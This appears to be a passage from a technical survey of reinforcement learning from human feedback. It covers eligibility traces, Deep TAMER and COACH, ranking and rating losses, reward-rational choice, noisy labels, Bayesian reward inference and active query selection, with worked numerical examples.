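The update multiplies the feedback by the eligibility trace e. With λ = 0.95, an action has about 60% as much weight as one ten steps later in the trace. The evaluator's strongest reward used λ = 0.9999, so it could reinforce a long sequence of actions almost equally. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH with such a trace still converges if the feedback equals the advantage. Later actions have an average advantage of zero, so their feedback adds nothing to the expected update for an earlier action.

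The delay a method should assume between an action and its feedback depends on the task as well as on reaction time. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) found that people training an agent to bowl waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the relevant action. Spreading the credit evenly over about four seconds worked better than concentrating it on delays below one second. Policy shaping has no built-in way to spread credit over earlier actions. Cederborg and colleagues paused Pac-Man after each move so that people could label it.

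### Versions with neural networks

The original TAMER and COACH used linear models with hand-made features. Deep TAMER predicts feedback from images with a neural network. Warnell and colleagues first trained part of the network to compress game images, which left fewer parameters to learn from human feedback. They also stored the feedback and reused each piece many times. Nine people each trained an agent on the Atari game Bowling for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 pieces of feedback per session. All nine agents matched or beat their trainers' scores, while the original TAMER learned nothing useful from the images. Bowling suits this method because each throw has a visible result within seconds.

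*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which also compresses images and reuses feedback. Because the policy has changed since the agent took a stored action, the algorithm weights that action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The agent learned tasks in the game Minecraft from images in 10 to 15 minutes. It always took its most probable action because people found random behaviour hard to judge, but the theory behind the update requires actions drawn at random from the policy.

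In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a network to estimate, from labels that may be wrong, whether an action is optimal. In simulation, the method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### Recent studies with people and robots

People tend to give more approval than disapproval. In the pilot study *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy and pressed keys to approve or disapprove. They gave more positive than negative feedback, even though half of the recordings showed clear failures. The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 when the robot had a cute face and 1.71 when it had a plainer one, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

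A bias towards approval affects the three readings differently. If an evaluator adds the same amount of praise to every action, TAMER's ranking of the actions stays the same. COACH's average update also stays the same if the agent samples its actions from the policy. Policy shaping counts each extra approval as new evidence, so it can favour whichever action the agent has tried most often. Real bias is unlikely to be so uniform. When an evaluator often praised poor actions, Eggers and colleagues randomly reversed some of the positive feedback, but they needed a reward function to detect the poor actions, and evaluators are often meant to replace that function.

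*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) lets people give feedback without pressing a key. It uses recordings from 12 people to train detectors of the brain's response to an error, and adds the detectors' output to a sparse reward. Agents learned faster with this signal for nearly all participants, even when the detector was only moderately accurate.

When to ask for feedback also matters. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in virtual reality beside a robot that carried the crates away. They gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance. For 21 of them, a question appeared after every third delivery, while the other 23 gave feedback whenever they chose.

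The prompted group answered more often, about nine times per person compared with five, with no clear increase in mental effort. But 93% of their answers were positive, compared with 78% in the other group, and their answers were a much poorer match for how safe they later said they had felt. The prompts appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The robot also stopped automatically before any collision, so its distance was always "sufficient" in a literal sense. The robot did not learn from the feedback during the experiment, so the study could not show whether fewer but more informative labels would have trained a safer robot.

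## Rankings, ratings, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions

A comparison of two segments gives an algorithm at most one bit of information, and people can usually express more. Someone watching a robot can rank five recordings, rate one of them out of ten, push the arm onto a better path, or explain what went wrong. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and argues that pairwise comparisons are a very limited way to communicate with an agent. But richer forms often take more effort or skill, and each needs its own assumption about how the feedback relates to the reward.

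### Rankings of several segments

An evaluator who ranks K segments sorts them from best to worst. The Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices: the evaluator picks the best segment, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If σ₁ is in first place, σ₂ in second place and σ_K in last place, the probability of the whole ranking is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ ≻ … ≻ σ_K) = Π exp R(σₖ) / (exp R(σₖ) + exp R(σₖ₊₁) + … + exp R(σ_K))

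where the product runs over all places k. The algorithm fits the scores by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability. With only two segments, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose segments A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The evaluator picks A first with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 66.5%, and then picks B over C with probability 73.1%. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 48.6% and a loss of 0.72. The reverse ranking has a probability of 2.4% and a loss of 3.7.

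An algorithm can also split the ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each. Three segments give three pairs, and five give ten. This wrongly treats the pairs as independent. Three independent comparisons of A, B and C would form a cycle about 13% of the time, but a ranking never contains one.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested both options with a vision-language model as the evaluator. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by their progress towards a goal. Each training run used 728 rankings. The pairwise methods judged the same number of pairs, and one of them, RL-VLM-F, needed two calls to the model per pair. The average success rates over five runs were:

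| Method | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Plackett–Luce, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Plackett–Luce, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings split into pairs, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings split into pairs, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings split into pairs, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
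| RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The standard errors were as large as 22 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The largest gap between the two ways of using the same rankings, 26% against 7% for pressing the button, was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Longer rankings did not reliably help, even though a ranking of five contains ten times as many comparisons as a single pair. The images came from random moments in training, and the model may have had trouble ordering those that showed similar progress.

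Katkuri and colleagues also tried one ranking of three images per round instead of four. The success rate for opening the drawer then averaged 49% with the Plackett–Luce loss, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

People may benefit more from seeing several segments at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a tool for comparing groups of behaviours. Users spent 21 minutes giving feedback with this tool and 21 minutes with ordinary pairwise comparison. The group tool produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions, but if the two tools were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the group tool would occur about 17% of the time.

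### Strength of preference and ratings

An evaluator can also report how much better one segment is than the other. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) calls one version of this scale feedback, in which the evaluator gives a number q from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means a strong preference for the first segment, −1 a strong preference for the second, and 0 no preference.

A simple way to use the answer is to set y = (1 + q)/2 in the cross-entropy loss from the first section. If q is 0.6, then y is 0.8, and the loss is lowest when the model predicts an 80% chance of choosing the first segment, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.4. If the evaluator had only chosen the first segment, the loss on that comparison would keep falling as the lead grew.

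Behaviour that evaluators don't intend as feedback can also show how strong a preference is. People tend to answer faster when one option is clearly better, but some people are generally faster than others. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore compares response times only within groups, such as one person's answers. Within a group, it treats a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference. It uses only the order of the response times, so it doesn't have to assume how many seconds correspond to how much reward.

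A rating gives a single segment a number, for example from 1 to 10. It resembles the approval signals of the previous section, with a finer scale. The algorithm usually fits rewards whose sum over the segment matches the rating v:

loss = (1/n) Σ (v − Σ r(s, a))²

The outer sum runs over the n rated segments and the inner sum over the steps of each segment. If the rewards in a segment add up to 6 and the evaluator rates it 8, the segment contributes 4 to the outer sum.

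Ratings do not settle the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 10, even the worst segment has a positive total, which can again reward an agent for never reaching its goal.

People also use the same scale in different ways. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used different numbers of rating levels and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. Policies trained on their ratings were only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings, so the inconsistency had little effect on performance in this small study.

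### Corrections

The evaluator gives a correction by improving what the agent did. As with takeovers, the algorithm can treat the corrected version as better than the original and use the pair as an ordinary comparison in the Bradley–Terry loss.

The most common corrections in robotics are physical, with a person pushing the robot's arm onto a different path. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving objects in the scene instead.

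A correction can also be a short phrase. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a person watches one trajectory and gives an instruction such as to move farther from the stove. The algorithm represents both the trajectory and the phrase as lists of numbers and adds them:

φ(improved trajectory) = φ(trajectory) + ψ(phrase)

It then fits a reward that prefers the improved trajectory to the original. The phrase contains more information than this comparison, because the person could have asked for something else, such as more speed. The loss therefore has a second term that makes the requested change score higher than the changes a sample of other phrases would have produced.

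### Demonstrations as preferences

A demonstration shows the agent how to do the task but doesn't include a worse alternative. An algorithm that treats the demonstration as a preference has to get that alternative from elsewhere, such as random behaviour or the agent's own attempts.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that ranks every good demonstration above all of the agent's attempts and every demonstration of failure below them. People can also rank the demonstrations within each group. The result is a partial order, because the agent's attempts are not ranked against each other unless an evaluator compares them.

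For each trajectory τ, the method imagines a choice between τ and everything below it in the order:

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′)))

The sum runs over all trajectories τ′ that are worse than τ, and β is a positive constant that measures the evaluator's reliability. Suppose there are two good demonstrations (D₁ is better than D₂), two attempts by the agent, and one failed demonstration. D₁ should be preferred to the other four trajectories, D₂ to the attempts and the failed demonstration, and each attempt only to the failed demonstration. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, plus a term that keeps the rewards smooth.

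If the total loss is below log 2, each probability must be above one half. This is possible only if τ scores higher than every trajectory ranked below it, so the learned rewards agree with every judgement.

In experiments with simulated feedback, Brown and colleagues found that LEOPARD did better than the usual practice of fitting a reward to demonstrations and then adjusting it with preferences. However, the method assumes that the agent will never surpass the demonstrator. If the agent does, the loss pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

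### Judgements about features and stated reasons

An evaluator can also judge a kind of situation instead of a particular recording, for example by stating that driving close to the car in front is bad. This description scores a set of similar states and actions, and the algorithm fits the reward for that set by squared error. A descriptive preference compares two such sets, as in "tailgating is worse than driving slowly", and the algorithm fits the reward with the Bradley–Terry loss. Both types apply to single steps, so they require little credit assignment, but the evaluator needs to know which features matter.

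Adding a reason to an ordinary comparison provides similar information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the algorithm may learn to prefer red. It would then choose a small red box over a large blue one. One sentence saying that the large box is better because of its size would remove the ambiguity.

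Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector ψ. It splits the vector φ that represents a trajectory into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Each part contributes to the trajectory's total reward. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to φ∥'s contribution, so the stated reason has to explain the choice. One version of the method adds a term that penalises any difference between the two trajectories in φ⊥'s contribution. This version works best when a few recurring reasons explain most choices. A looser version only requires the stated reason to account for more of the difference than everything else does.

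Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of competing methods when misleading features such as colour changed, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks. The method can transfer to new tasks because a reason such as avoiding collisions has the same vector in every task.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. In 350 comparisons, people chose the better of two clips of a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. A neural network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons from the same internal representation. Some versions also used regularisation, which penalised large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps.

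The researchers added the learned reward to the task's own reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. They measured how often the robot reached its goal safely and how often three annotators preferred its behaviour in blind comparisons:

| Training of the reward model | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
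| With reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| With regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to preferences helped a lot, but regularisation helped at least as much and required nothing extra from the evaluator. Combining reasons with regularisation brought no consistent gain over regularisation alone, so part of the benefit of reasons may have come from reducing overfitting.

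### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many of these forms with a single formula. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. Each option stands for a trajectory ψ(c), which is what makes it possible to calculate the option's reward. The evaluator usually picks an option with a high reward but sometimes makes mistakes:

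P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all options c′ in C. The evaluator chooses at random if β is 0 and becomes more reliable as β increases. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, the formula uses their expected reward.

The forms differ in what the evaluator could have chosen and in what each option means:

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
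|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | All trajectories that obey the instruction |

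The meaning of a person's feedback depends on what other feedback they could have given, even when nobody lists the options. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted that would probably have told it to stay where it was, so the robot can infer that it should keep moving.

Consider a robot arm that is about to carry a cup of coffee over a laptop. A person pushes it aside. The push moves one point of the planned path, and the algorithm bends the rest smoothly to fit while keeping both ends in place. Suppose the reward is −1 for each extra step and −w for each step above the laptop. The robot thinks it equally likely that the laptop doesn't matter (w = 0) and that it does (w = 2). To keep the example small, there are only three options:

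| Option | Steps above the laptop | Extra steps | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 4 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Small push | 2 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Large push | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

The person gives a large push. With β = 1, the formula gives this choice a probability of 3.5% if the laptop doesn't matter and 87.6% if it does. The robot should therefore put the probability that the laptop matters at 96%, and it can use this estimate on other paths and with other objects on the table.

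The formula also makes different forms of feedback easy to combine. If the answers are independent given the reward, the algorithm multiplies their probabilities, or equivalently adds their losses, with a separate β for each form. But the calculation depends on the options the person chose from, which often have to be guessed. A demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, and there are usually far too many to sum over. The person may have been unable to perform some of them.

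In an example by Jeon and colleagues, a single demonstration rules out more reward functions than a single comparison. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a complete set of comparisons leaves less ambiguity than a complete set of demonstrations or corrections, because a comparison can involve any two trajectories, while demonstrations and corrections only show what is better from the same starting state. The results are compatible because the second is about complete sets, and nobody can collect every comparison in a large problem.

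### Misjudging the evaluator's reliability

In the laptop example, the robot's conclusion depended on β. With β = 0.1, the large push has a probability of 28% if the laptop doesn't matter and 41% if it does, so the robot should be only 60% sure that the laptop matters. If the person had bumped into the arm by accident, the robot would be right to be this cautious rather than 96% sure.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If people always choose the best option, the true reward remains among the best explanations for any value of β. But if someone chooses an option whose true reward is g below the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βg). For a large push when the laptop doesn't matter, g is 3, so the probability is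 at most 5% with β = 1 and about one in three million with β = 5. If β is set for a very reliable person, a single mistake like this will almost rule out the true reward.

The tests used small grid worlds with simulated demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. When the feedback was very noisy, fitting the noise parameter β to calibration data gave much better results than the usual assumption of β = 1. Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments. It didn't help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, because no single value of β approximates that bias well.

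Demonstrations provided the most information when people were reliable, but comparisons were better when they were not, even with the same β for both. An unreliable demonstrator can choose from a huge number of uninformative trajectories, whereas the algorithm can restrict a comparison to two informative ones. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations worked best early in training and comparisons later, but that order may be wrong for people who demonstrate badly.

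Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm could choose which type of feedback to ask for. However, to measure β, the researchers had to tell people which reward to pursue, which may be difficult outside an experiment.

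### Six forms compared in simulation

The broadest comparison of these forms comes from Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six of them in ten environments: six tasks with walking, running or swimming robots, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. The agents' behaviour came from different stages of training, so it ranged from poor to expert. For each form, a program produced 10,000 items of feedback:

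| Form | What the program did | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Divided the range of true returns into ten equal parts and gave each segment a score from 1 to 10 | Squared error |
| Comparisons | Preferred the segment with the higher true return, leaving out near ties | Bradley–Terry |
| Demonstrations | Preferred an expert policy's segment to random behaviour | Bradley–Terry |
| Corrections | Preferred an expert policy's segment to the agent's segment from the same starting state | Bradley–Terry |
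| Descriptions | Grouped similar steps into clusters and gave each cluster its average true reward | Squared error |
| Descriptive preferences | Preferred the cluster with the higher average true reward | Bradley–Terry |

Segments had up to 50 steps. For each form of feedback, the researchers fitted a reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent on its predictions. They repeated this with five feedback sets.

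Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were best for the swimming robot. In three environments, at least some forms of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, including the swimming robot and a four-legged one, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Other forms of feedback often matched or beat pairwise comparisons, the usual choice.

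Metz and colleagues then added noise to the feedback. Descriptions were the most robust to it. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying too much on pairs that were nearly equal. With fewer feedback items, performance fell less for comparisons than for ratings and descriptions.

A reward model that correlated more closely with the true reward did not reliably produce a better agent. For the four-legged robot, learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, but the agents performed poorly. For the humanoid robot, demonstrations led to nearly expert behaviour despite a low correlation. Reward shaping can change a reward considerably without changing the best policy, and a model that is accurate on recorded behaviour can still be wrong about new behaviour the agent discovers during training.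 Training an agent with a learned reward is therefore a much better test than checking the reward against recorded data.

Combining all six forms had mixed results. The researchers rescaled the six reward models' predictions and averaged them, either equally or with more weight on models with more certain predictions. For one running robot, the combination matched the best single form. For a two-legged walking robot, it did no better than the average single form, and sometimes worse. In an earlier trial with the running robot, corrections were the weakest form, and every pair without them did better than either of its forms alone. This suggests that adding a poor source can cancel the benefit of combining forms. Brown and colleagues also found that mixing forms often helped. Neither study used feedback from people.

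The strong results for descriptions need heavy qualification because the program calculated the descriptions from the true reward, averaging over all the similar steps in the data. Together, 10,000 descriptions therefore summarize the function that the algorithm is supposed to learn, whereas a comparison gives only one answer about two whole segments. A person writing descriptions would have to understand what each cluster of joint angles and motor commands meant and then estimate its average reward. Demonstrations and corrections had a different advantage, since they came from policies already trained on the true reward. The corrections also required resetting the simulator to the start of each segment.

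The experiment gave each form the same number of items without considering how much effort an item would take, which can differ greatly for people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares two groups of 12 people who taught a robot by answering preference questions or by guiding its arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, the average score for physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the hand-guided demonstrations. Physical demand is only one part of effort, and a gap is expected because moving a robot arm is harder work than choosing between two options. Jeon and colleagues note that an algorithm choosing between forms could subtract the effort each requires from the information it expects to gain. The algorithm would need estimates of the time and mental effort each form takes, and Ghosal and colleagues left those estimates to future work.

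## Learning a reward function and choosing what to ask

An algorithm needs a loss function to fit a score to human feedback. It also needs an estimate of its uncertainty to choose the next question.

### Loss functions and mistaken answers

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum of trajectory features, U(τ) = θ · ψ(τ). For each comparison, let d be the score of the preferred trajectory minus the score of the rejected one. Of the losses that Wirth and colleagues list, three are enough to show the main differences:

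- The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − d).
- The 0/1 loss is 1 if d is negative and 0 otherwise.
- The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−d)), which is the cross-entropy loss of the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the only feature is how many metres a walking robot covers in a clip, with a weight of w, and the evaluator wants the robot to walk. In four comparisons, the evaluator prefers a clip in which the robot walks one metre farther. In the fifth, the evaluator presses the wrong key and rejects a clip in which it walks five metres farther. The lead d is then w in the first four comparisons and −5w in the fifth. The table gives the total loss for a weight that rewards walking and for one that penalises it:

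| Loss | w = 5 | w = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 26.0 | 4.8 |
| 0/1 | 1 | 4 |
| Logistic | 25.0 | 3.5 |
| Logistic, assuming 10% random answers | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 − tanh(d) | 2.0 | 5.0 |

With the hinge and logistic losses, the weight with the wrong sign fits better. A smaller positive weight would not change this, because the best weight is negative for both losses, at −0.2 for the hinge loss and about −0.07 for the logistic loss. Both losses keep growing with the size of an error, so a single mistake on a very unequal pair can outweigh four correct answers.

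The 0/1 loss only counts errors, so it gives the right sign. However, Wirth and colleagues point out that it is hard to minimise and doesn't measure how badly a score violates a preference. A small change to the weights usually leaves the count the same, so the algorithm has no direction in which to adjust them.

The losses in the last two rows of the table limit how much any one answer can add. The limit is 3.0 for the first, with the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed, and 2 for the second. But both losses also have a worse local minimum at a small negative weight, and gradient descent starting from w = 0 would get stuck there.

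Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) propose Soft-TAC, a loss of the last kind, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They prove that, in the limit where Soft-TAC becomes a 0/1 loss, mistaken labels don't change the best reward function as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The result holds even if the error rate differs from pair to pair, which matters because people make more mistakes when comparing similar clips.

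The clearest result for Soft-TAC comes from the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where a program ranked 1,429 pairs of recordings by lap time. The researchers fitted only the weight on progress along the track. With the cross-entropy loss, pairs that did not fit the model cancelled out the rest, leaving a weight of 0.5. Soft-TAC learned a weight of 7.0, and its agents averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy.

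With human labels, the advantage was less certain. In a lunar landing task with 148 comparisons, the success rate was 70% for Soft-TAC and 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their average returns were 1,011 and 991, respectively, both far below the 2,540 that agents reached with the true reward.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark whose simulated evaluators can make mistakes, showed that even 10% wrong labels can substantially reduce performance. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) concludes from the same benchmark that two leading methods, including that of Christiano and colleagues, perform well only when the evaluator makes no errors.

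An algorithm can also try to discard wrong labels. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models side by side. Each model selects the 60% of comparisons in a batch whose labels best match its predictions, and the next model trains on those. The method also uses one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of the labels flipped, it reached success rates of up to 90% on simulated robot-arm tasks and beat other methods that had the same demonstrations by roughly 40 to 70 percentage points. However, the flips didn't depend on how similar the clips were, so they were probably easier to filter out than the systematic mistakes of a person who misunderstands the task.

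### Keeping a distribution over scores

A single set of fitted weights does not show how well the answers determine them. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability for every possible θ and update it with each answer:

Pr(θ | answers) ∝ Pr(θ) × Π P(answer | θ)

Pr(θ) is the probability before any answers, and the product runs over all the answers so far. For example, suppose there are only four candidate reward functions, each with a probability of 25%, and three trajectories with these scores:

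| Trajectory | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the best so far | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the evaluator prefers C to A, the Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a probability of almost 100% under candidate 1 and 12% under each of the others. The probability of candidate 1 therefore rises to 74%, and that of each other candidate falls to 9%. The expected score of C rises from 5.5 to 10.4, whereas an algorithm that kept only the best-fitting candidate would score C at 13. Wirth and colleagues make the same point about real problems, noting that maximising the likelihood directly is more optimistic because it disregards uncertainty.

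Real problems have infinitely many candidates, so the algorithm usually has to approximate the distribution by sampling from it, which takes a lot of computation. Wirth and colleagues also describe a method that needs less computation and models the scores with a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions. A robot used this method to learn how to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. With a large neural network, a common shortcut is to train several copies and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree.

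### The system of Christiano and colleagues

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined this shortcut with a neural reward model and a policy that kept training while people answered. Their system worked as follows:

1. An untrained policy produces the first clips. People made 500 comparisons of such clips for each Atari game, and a quarter of all comparisons for each robot task.
2. Three neural networks learn to predict the answers. Each trains on its own random sample of the comparisons. The system rescales their rewards and averages them.
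3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the averaged reward.
4. The system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and sends people the pairs on which the three networks' predictions vary most.
5. The networks keep training on the new answers. The system asks fewer questions as training goes on, and for Atari it uses only the latest 3,000 labels, so that answers about old behaviour don't dominate.

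The researchers also removed clues about the true reward. They blacked out the score display in the Atari games and kept episodes running after a robot fell over, since the agent could have learned from an early ending that falling was bad.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human answers were usually between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated evaluator's, depending on the task. They were more useful than the simulated evaluator's on a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

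On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, agents trained on human labels usually did as well as those trained on simulated labels, or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained with a similar algorithm on the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels came from a single run, so small differences mean little.

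The system also learned behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. The researchers taught Hopper to do repeated backflips and land upright by making 900 comparisons themselves, which took less than an hour. For the Atari experiments, they estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and a day of computing about $25, so human time was no longer the overwhelming expense.

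In ablation experiments, single frames were much less informative than clips, so matching the results would have taken many more comparisons. For the robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from each clip's true total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. The benefit of choosing questions by disagreement was less clear, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

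### Ways of choosing a question

The trajectories in the table above can show how the main selection rules differ. Suppose the algorithm has to decide whether to compare A with B or with C. It could also show A twice, which would obviously be a waste of time:

| Selection rule | A and B | A and C | A and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of selection | 5.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Volume removed, at least | 50% | 34% | 50% |
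| Information gain, in bits | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Disagreement (variance of predictions) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |

**Expected utility of selection** is the higher of the two scores under each candidate, averaged over the candidates. C is worth asking about because it might be far better than A, and if it isn't, the agent still has A. Akrour and colleagues used this rule in 2012 because they wanted to find a good policy quickly and cared about an accurate utility function only insofar as it helped them do that.

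The algorithm could not average over every possible θ, so it fitted two ranking support vector machines for each new trajectory, one as if the expert preferred the new trajectory and the other as if the expert preferred the old one. It scored the new trajectory with the first and the old one with the second, then added the two scores, giving more weight to the score whose assumed preference was easier to reconcile with earlier rankings.

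**Volume removal** selects the question that rules out as many candidate reward functions as possible. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed it for simulated driving. Their algorithm generates new trajectories that obey the car's dynamics instead of picking from recorded ones. If evaluators make mistakes, an answer usually reduces a candidate's weight rather than ruling it out completely. The figures in the table are the total weight lost after the less informative answer.

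With Bradley–Terry probabilities, this version of the rule can favour pairs that people find nearly impossible to tell apart. For example, comparing A with itself halves the weight of every candidate, which counts as removing 50% of the volume even though the candidates' relative weights stay the same.

**Information gain** subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the right candidate were known. It is highest when each candidate strongly favors one answer but the candidates favor different answers. All four candidates' predictions about A and B are fairly uncertain, since the scores differ by only 1, so that question would provide little information. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends information gain because it avoids such questions, which makes answering easier for people and reduces wrong answers. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft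 and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes it as the standard choice and cites evidence that learning is also faster with it than with volume removal.

**Ensemble disagreement** is the rule Christiano and colleagues used to choose queries. It is easy to compute, but an ensemble of three networks gives only a rough picture of the possible reward functions. In the table, the four candidates represent the networks.

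*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) notes that volume removal and information gain are both meant to reduce uncertainty about the reward function's parameters. Some of that uncertainty may not matter. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, asking questions to distinguish them takes up the evaluator's time without improving the policy.

### When chosen questions beat random ones

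Choosing questions helps most clearly when the reward depends on few features. Akrour and colleagues tested their rule on an artificial ranking problem with 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions. The rule beat random choice in low dimensions, but as the number of dimensions grew, this advantage disappeared and their approximation became less accurate.

On mountain car and the cancer simulation, their method needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert demonstration. That comparison did not include randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from choosing questions well. Sadigh and colleagues compared their method with ones that lacked question selection, using rewards that were weighted sums of a few features, and found that theirs approached the desired reward faster.

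With neural networks, the benefit of choosing questions depends on how well the algorithm estimates its own uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared chosen and random questions for five ways of estimating it. Chosen questions were significantly better with three of them, including an ensemble, but not with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network. The paper's own method did about as well with random questions as with chosen ones.

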